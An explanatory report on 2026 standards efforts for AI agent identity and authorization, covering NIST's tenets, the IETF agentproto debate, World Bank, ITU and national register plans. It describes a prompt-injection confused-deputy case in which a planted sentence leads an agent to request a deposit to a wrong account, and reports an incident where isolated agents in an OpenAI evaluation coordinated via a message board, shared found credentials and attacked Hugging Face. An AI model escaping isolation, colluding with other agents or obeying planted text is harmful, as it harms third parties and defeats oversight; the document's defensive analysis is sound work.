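If every request must include proof of who sent it and on what authority, companies that have never dealt with each other need to agree in advance on what counts as proof. Standards bodies usually produce such agreements. During 2026 several of them set out what they think agents need, and they disagree mainly about how much of it has to be new.

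### From a concept paper to ten tenets

On February 5, 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which demonstrates security methods using commercial products, published a concept paper for a possible project on agents. The paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, consists largely of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict them.

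NIST also asks how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that an agent produces by combining data. Suppose an employee is allowed to see each team's total salary and, separately, its list of members. If a team has only one member, an agent that combines the two sources reveals that person's salary.

NIST also asked whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a single task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) favors short-lived identities. It proposes tying each identity to facts such as the signature of the agent's current code and model, and rechecking those facts at every critical operation. This would catch a swapped model, but not a mistaken rule saved in the agent's memory.

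The proposed project was fairly narrow. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* (2026) reports that the project excluded standalone language models and systems that only retrieve documents for them. The paper pointed to existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE.

NIST received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of work (Biometric Update). NIST decided to cover consumer services as well as enterprises, and it has since published a summary of the comments. The project's page is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI, so it doesn't refer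 to a more powerful kind of system here.

The tenets followed on October 27 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Booth wrote them with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.

### What the tenets require

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarizes the ten tenets as a set of connected requirements. The table matches them with existing standards, most of which NIST recommended in August. The right-hand column is an inference from the cases of Muse, A2A, MCP and AP2, not a list from NIST.

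| Requirement | Standards that help | What remains difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent has its own identity | SPIFFE, WIMSE | Recognizing a stranger's agent |
| Someone can trace it to whoever launched it | OAuth tokens that name the user and the agent | Finding the owner after credentials expire |
| It acts under delegated authority | Transaction tokens | Carrying the chain between companies |
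| It gets as little access as possible | Rich Authorization Requests | Turning a goal into permissions |
| Its access is temporary and revocable | Short-lived OAuth tokens, DPoP | Stopping every agent in a chain quickly |
| People step in when the stakes rise | No agreed standard | Approvals that nobody reads |
| Its permissions don't depend on its own decisions | AuthZEN | Writing rules that match what the user wants |
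| It can't alter the record of its actions | SCITT | Events that nobody recorded |

Rich Authorization Requests let an application request a detailed permission, such as one payment of a stated amount, whereas ordinary OAuth often uses a broad label such as "payments". AuthZEN gives software a common way to check with a separate policy service whether to allow an action.

NIST acknowledges that standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. It also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", so filtering what a model reads and writes can't replace limits on what the agent may do.

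The tenets are meant to work together. Biometric Update's example is a confused deputy attack, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. This is what happened in the hotel case, where a planted sentence led B to request a $180 deposit to the wrong account. According to NIST, stopping such an attack takes four things in combination:

1. Delegation. C learns that B is acting for the traveler and with what limits.
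2. Least privilege. Those limits allow deposits of up to $200, but only to businesses in a verified directory.
3. Policy separation. The limits sit outside B's model, so the hotel's page can't change them.
4. Deterministic decisions. Ordinary code compares the payment with the limits and always gives the same answer for the same request.

C then refuses the payment because the account isn't in the directory. If the traveler's only limit had been the $200 maximum, C would have paid the attacker even though all four mechanisms worked as designed. The tenets make good rules enforceable, but somebody still has to think of those rules, such as the one about payees.

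NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets in enterprise and consumer settings, then publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercially available technology. The guide should help companies adopt what already works, but it is less likely to help with difficulties in the right-hand column that no commercial product addresses.

### A group without an agreed scope

The IETF is considering a new protocol of its own. Its January blog post, *Agentic AI communications* (2026), describes an early side meeting in Montreal that drew 125 people in person and about as many online. Questions at the meeting included how agents find each other, how to control permissions when a user hands over credentials, and how to keep people involved without exhausting them with prompts.

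By the July 23 session in Vienna, the organizers had drafted a charter for a working group called agentproto. They wanted to add a layer between protocols such as MCP and A2A and the underlying network connections. This layer would keep track of a job across agents, media and interruptions. For example, if a traveler says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" while an agent is downloading a large file, the cancellation should reach every agent working on the hotel without waiting for the download to finish, and the flight should stay booked.

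The charter also included a framework document describing how to combine this layer with other groups' work. Identity would come from WIMSE and OAuth, and discovery from DAWN, a separate IETF effort on finding agents. The chairs listed DMSC, which covers collaboration among multiple agents, as another related effort. They said agentproto could coordinate with these efforts but not direct them.

The chairs then asked for a show of hands on eight questions:

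| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
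| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These counts aren't binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists. Oddly, three quarters of those with an opinion supported forming a group "with this charter", while about as large a share rejected the scope. Many probably expected the charter to change first. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the organizers, also warned that asking whether the scope is correct differs from asking whether it is complete.

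The last two rows may matter more for whether anyone will use the result. Of those who answered, 71% offered to write or review documents, but only 38% offered to implement the protocols. The comparison is rough because the chairs added the last question during the session and far fewer people answered it.

### Wait, do less, or leave it to the agents

Farrell doubted that agents could safely pass around such complicated authorization information. He wanted to drop the framework and wait for others to build a proof of concept, after which the IETF could decide which gaps to fill. Trammell thought the IETF could do something useful now if it attempted much less. In his view, agents are just programs communicating with each other, and what is new is how quickly their connections form and change. He asked for the smallest set of basic building blocks that this requires, and later suggested an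 identifier that agents pass along, with simple rules for passing it.

Mark Nottingham asked why a protocol would handle context better than the agents at either end would. Richard Barnes also suspected that this was a problem for applications to solve, and pointed out that none of the internet's established protocols for email, web pages or remote logins can pause and resume a session.

The proponents answered each of these objections, according to the IETF minutes. Cullen Jennings agreed with Farrell that some uses may have no reasonably secure solution today, but he saw the IETF's strictness about security as a reason to do the work there. Suresh Krishnan told those who wanted a smaller scope that the framework would mostly package other groups' work in a form developers can use. Hesham Moussa argued that existing transport protocols supply some of what agents need, but none keeps an agent's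 context through interruptions and reconnections. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, added that dozens of agent frameworks each have their own transport, so connecting them takes custom code for every pair.

The endpoint objection is strong for one conversation between two agents, because each can store whatever it needs. It is weaker for the canceled hotel booking, because although A can manage its own records, B and the hotel's agent must recognize the same cancellation and know which booking it concerns. That requires a shared message and a shared identifier, which is close to Trammell's minimum and doesn't by itself justify a new layer. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has context identifiers, and Trammell replied that the group could define what they mean.

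Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind MCP and A2A would rebuild their protocols on IETF work. The best reply was that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, which shows interest but not a plan to adopt that work. Five days later, the MCP project removed sessions from its protocol. Jonathan Rosenberg had already cited MCP's difficulty with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed, but that difficulty could also suggest that large services work better without sessions.

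Ted Hardie proposed rewriting the charter around passing context between parties that don't share a trust domain, and finishing the framework before the protocol. Several speakers liked this compromise. The session ended with plans for a new mailing list and a revised scope.

### What the November meeting discussed

The IETF met again in San Francisco in November. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes debates there on OAuth, WIMSE and AUDIT. The IETF had declined to give AUDIT a session in July but gave it one this time. Flanagan reports no decision on forming agentproto.

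A joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed how OAuth's client identifiers have never clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it, as in the Muse case. The distinction matters more when an agent creates a helper for part of a job, because the service the helper contacts may need to know about the helper, its parent, the software they share, or none of these.

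Flanagan finds the work of these groups interesting but asks why anyone needs to know an agent's identity. A service may want to identify an agent to assign liability, block attacks, serve it more efficiently or protect its advertising, and each purpose requires different information. Some purposes don't require identity, since an agent can prove that it is allowed to perform an action without revealing who authorized it.

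She also thinks that traces of agents' work could expose more than web tracking does. A record of visits to airline sites suggests that someone wants to travel. An agent's instructions might also reveal that the user has a medical condition, can pay only a certain amount, and is going to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. Passing the user's intent along a chain of agents, as several designs propose, would spread these details unless each agent receives only its own part.

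### What a government service can check

Governments face the same questions when an agent applies for a benefit or renews a license. Ukraine's Diia.AI already lets people request an income certificate by chat, and an Abu Dhabi service renews trade licenses before they expire.

At a webinar on November 11, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well public infrastructure can answer four questions. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports the ratings:

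- Who approved this action? Strong, because national ID systems can authenticate the person.
- On whose behalf is the agent acting? Partial.
- May this person represent this company? Weak, and often a matter of administrative records alone.
- Does this particular action fall within the agent's authority? "To be built."

The ratings are one specialist's judgment, without measurements, but their order fits the evidence from A2A and AP2, where identifying a party was also much easier than showing what it may do. Researchers who study agent protocols rarely address the third question, and usually assume that the principal is entitled to give the instruction. If an employee tells an agent to sell a company's van, a perfect delegation chain back to her doesn't show that she may sell it.

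Eichholtzer wants each grant of authority to record who gave it, who may use it and for whom, which acts it covers and with what limits, whether it is still valid, and whether the holder may pass it on. The grant should also state whether the agent may act alone. Some companies require two directors to approve a large payment, and a simple chain of delegation cannot express this requirement.

A service could check such a grant in three ways. It could keep its own record, which requires no outside help, but the user would have to register the agent separately with each service. It could query an official source, as services in Finland do through Suomi.fi e-Authorizations. This gives a current answer, but it reveals every transaction to the source, which has to stay online. Or the agent could carry a signed credential that works offline, though the service might not find out that the user had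 recently withdrawn the grant.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states, launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents on July 9, with the backing of 54 governments. The group can't issue binding standards but passes its reports to bodies that can, chiefly the ITU's Study Group 17, whose work includes X.509, the certificate format used in TLS. The study group's list of projects on agents grew from eight to 25 in a year. Its chair, Arnaud Taddei, argues that standards can't wait for a mature market because agents are already acting without proof of authority. In Vienna, he had opposed agentproto's framework and urged the IETF to use the ITU's work.

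### One register or many

China has announced its first national standard for connecting agents. Biometric Update, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the seven-part plan calls for a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all AI agents. Estonia also plans to assign digital identities to agents.

The World Bank's advice leaves more to individual services. It recommends that they accept only verifiable agents and keep a register of trusted ones, and that each agent be linked to a known provider. NIST's tenets also require every agent to have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, but the standards NIST recommends let each organization name its own agents. The Web Bot Auth draft needs no register of agents because a website looks up the key under the operator's domain.

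With one national identity system, the authority could revoke a fraudulent agent's identity everywhere in the country and keep the dated record of owners that short-lived credentials don't provide. But it could also shut out an agent for political reasons, or see which services a person's agent uses if those services check its identity online. If each service keeps its own register, a mistake by one affects only that service, but a dishonest agent that one service removes can keep using the others until they hear about it. Small developers may suffer most from separate registers, because they would have to apply to many of them to get their agents accepted.

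A common format with many issuers would be a middle course, as X.509 certificates already are. The ITU's focus group hopes to avoid the problem with national identity systems for people, which still work poorly across borders. If China requires its own agent identities and other countries adopt something else, an AI agent that books hotels in China and abroad may need two identities, and someone will have to vouch that both belong to the same agent.

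### What each agenda leaves out

Academic surveys cover more attacks than the standards bodies do, but their coverage is uneven. Anbiaee and colleagues compared 18 earlier studies. Eight examined attacks on MCP, six on A2A, one on the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and none on Agora, a protocol agents use to negotiate how to communicate. None of the 18 rated how serious the risks were. The comparison favors their own paper, the only one with a mark in every column, but the lack of work on the less popular protocols is probably real.

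The table includes their survey and two others from 2025, one by Kong and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues on networks of agents. The comments on the Kong and Wang surveys follow Anbiaee and colleagues' comparison. Explicit exclusions are labelled as such. The other topics are missing from the published summaries, but the body concerned may cover them elsewhere.

| Agenda | Problems it names | What it omits |
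| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | Identity, delegation, auditing, non-repudiation, prompt injection | Whether an agent has the skills it claims |
| IETF's agentproto | Context, interruptions, several media | Agents' behavior (excluded); identity and authorization (left to other groups) |
| World Bank | Authority to represent others, impersonation, informed consent, redress | Where the contents of a request came from |
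| ITU focus group | Identity, delegated authority, accountability | Binding standards (left to other bodies) |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | Access control, supply chains and reliable operation in four protocols | Experiments on protocols other than MCP |
| Kong and colleagues | Attacks on MCP and A2A, with experiments | Ratings of each risk |
| Wang and colleagues | Authentication, trust between agents, privacy, robots | Experiments and ratings |

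Identity appears in some form in nearly every row, but the behavior of groups of agents gets little attention. An incident in July showed why group behavior matters. About 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation, which should have been isolated from one another, set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research.

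Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the agents had found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. Tying each credential to one agent's key would have made the credentials they found much less useful. But it wouldn't have revealed that hundreds of agents were cooperating, because a check on a single request can't show what other agents are doing.

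William Zhang of the World Bank therefore wants operators to monitor groups of agents as well as individual ones, and to be able to suspend them. The ITU's focus group is considering work on collective behavior. In Vienna, Altanai Bisht objected on similar grounds to agentproto's exclusion of behavior, saying that a protocol should at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse. Monitoring is easiest when one company runs all the agents, as OpenAI did. If a hundred companies each run seven agents, each company might see nothing unusual, and they would have to share the kind of records that worry Flanagan to find the pattern.

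### Extend the old standards or start again

The people who wrote to NIST also disagreed about whether to combine existing standards, as Kasselman and colleagues do, or create a new protocol, as Hardt does. Galluzzo described the disagreement as whether standards should be "evolutionary or revolutionary", and said that the evolutionary camp is larger. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that one industry coalition called agents an evolution of AI and not a new paradigm. The coalition wants new work to concentrate on what makes agents unique.

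The numbers don't settle whether to extend existing standards, because companies that already sell OAuth products have an obvious reason to prefer that. The experience of the Kantara Initiative, an industry group on digital identity, is more interesting because the group planned to extend its catalog of identity risks to agents but concluded that agents needed a separate one. Agents can appear without any standard process for issuing credentials, exist for seconds or indefinitely, and be copied at scale. Their abilities can also grow while their permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls identity drift.

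That is good evidence for a new list of risks but weaker evidence for new protocols. A short-lived SPIFFE credential suits an agent that exists for seconds, and a service doesn't need a new kind of token to recheck permissions after a model update.

The company Hushmesh makes a better argument for starting again in a comment on NIST's August post. An agent depends on the people who run it, its cloud host, its key storage and its policy system, and the protocols leave many of these out. If three agents in a chain each depend on ten such parties, a service at the end relies on up to 30, most of which it can't identify. Hushmesh wants identifiers that link an agent to everything it depends on, in a way others can verify. The company is promoting its own design, and a list of 30 dependencies wouldn't show which ones deserve trust. But the problem is real, and adding another field to an access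 token wouldn't solve it.

SpruceID, a company that works on digital credentials, has asked NIST to compare the security, scalability and operating cost of OAuth-based delegation with those of a system in which agents carry credentials defining what they may do. NIST could test both systems on the trip, with B choosing a payment service that its company has no contract with. It could measure how long C keeps accepting authority that the traveler has withdrawn, how many companies learn who she is, and how much administrators must set up beforehand.

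OAuth would probably do well inside one enterprise, where a single administrator can arrange the necessary trust, so the test between companies with no prior relationship would be more informative. If OAuth with its extensions works there after modest setup, there is little reason to replace it. The case for a new design becomes much stronger if OAuth works only when the companies have already agreed on a common authorization server. NIST would need to include prototypes, because a demonstration limited to commercial products would favor the standards those products already use.
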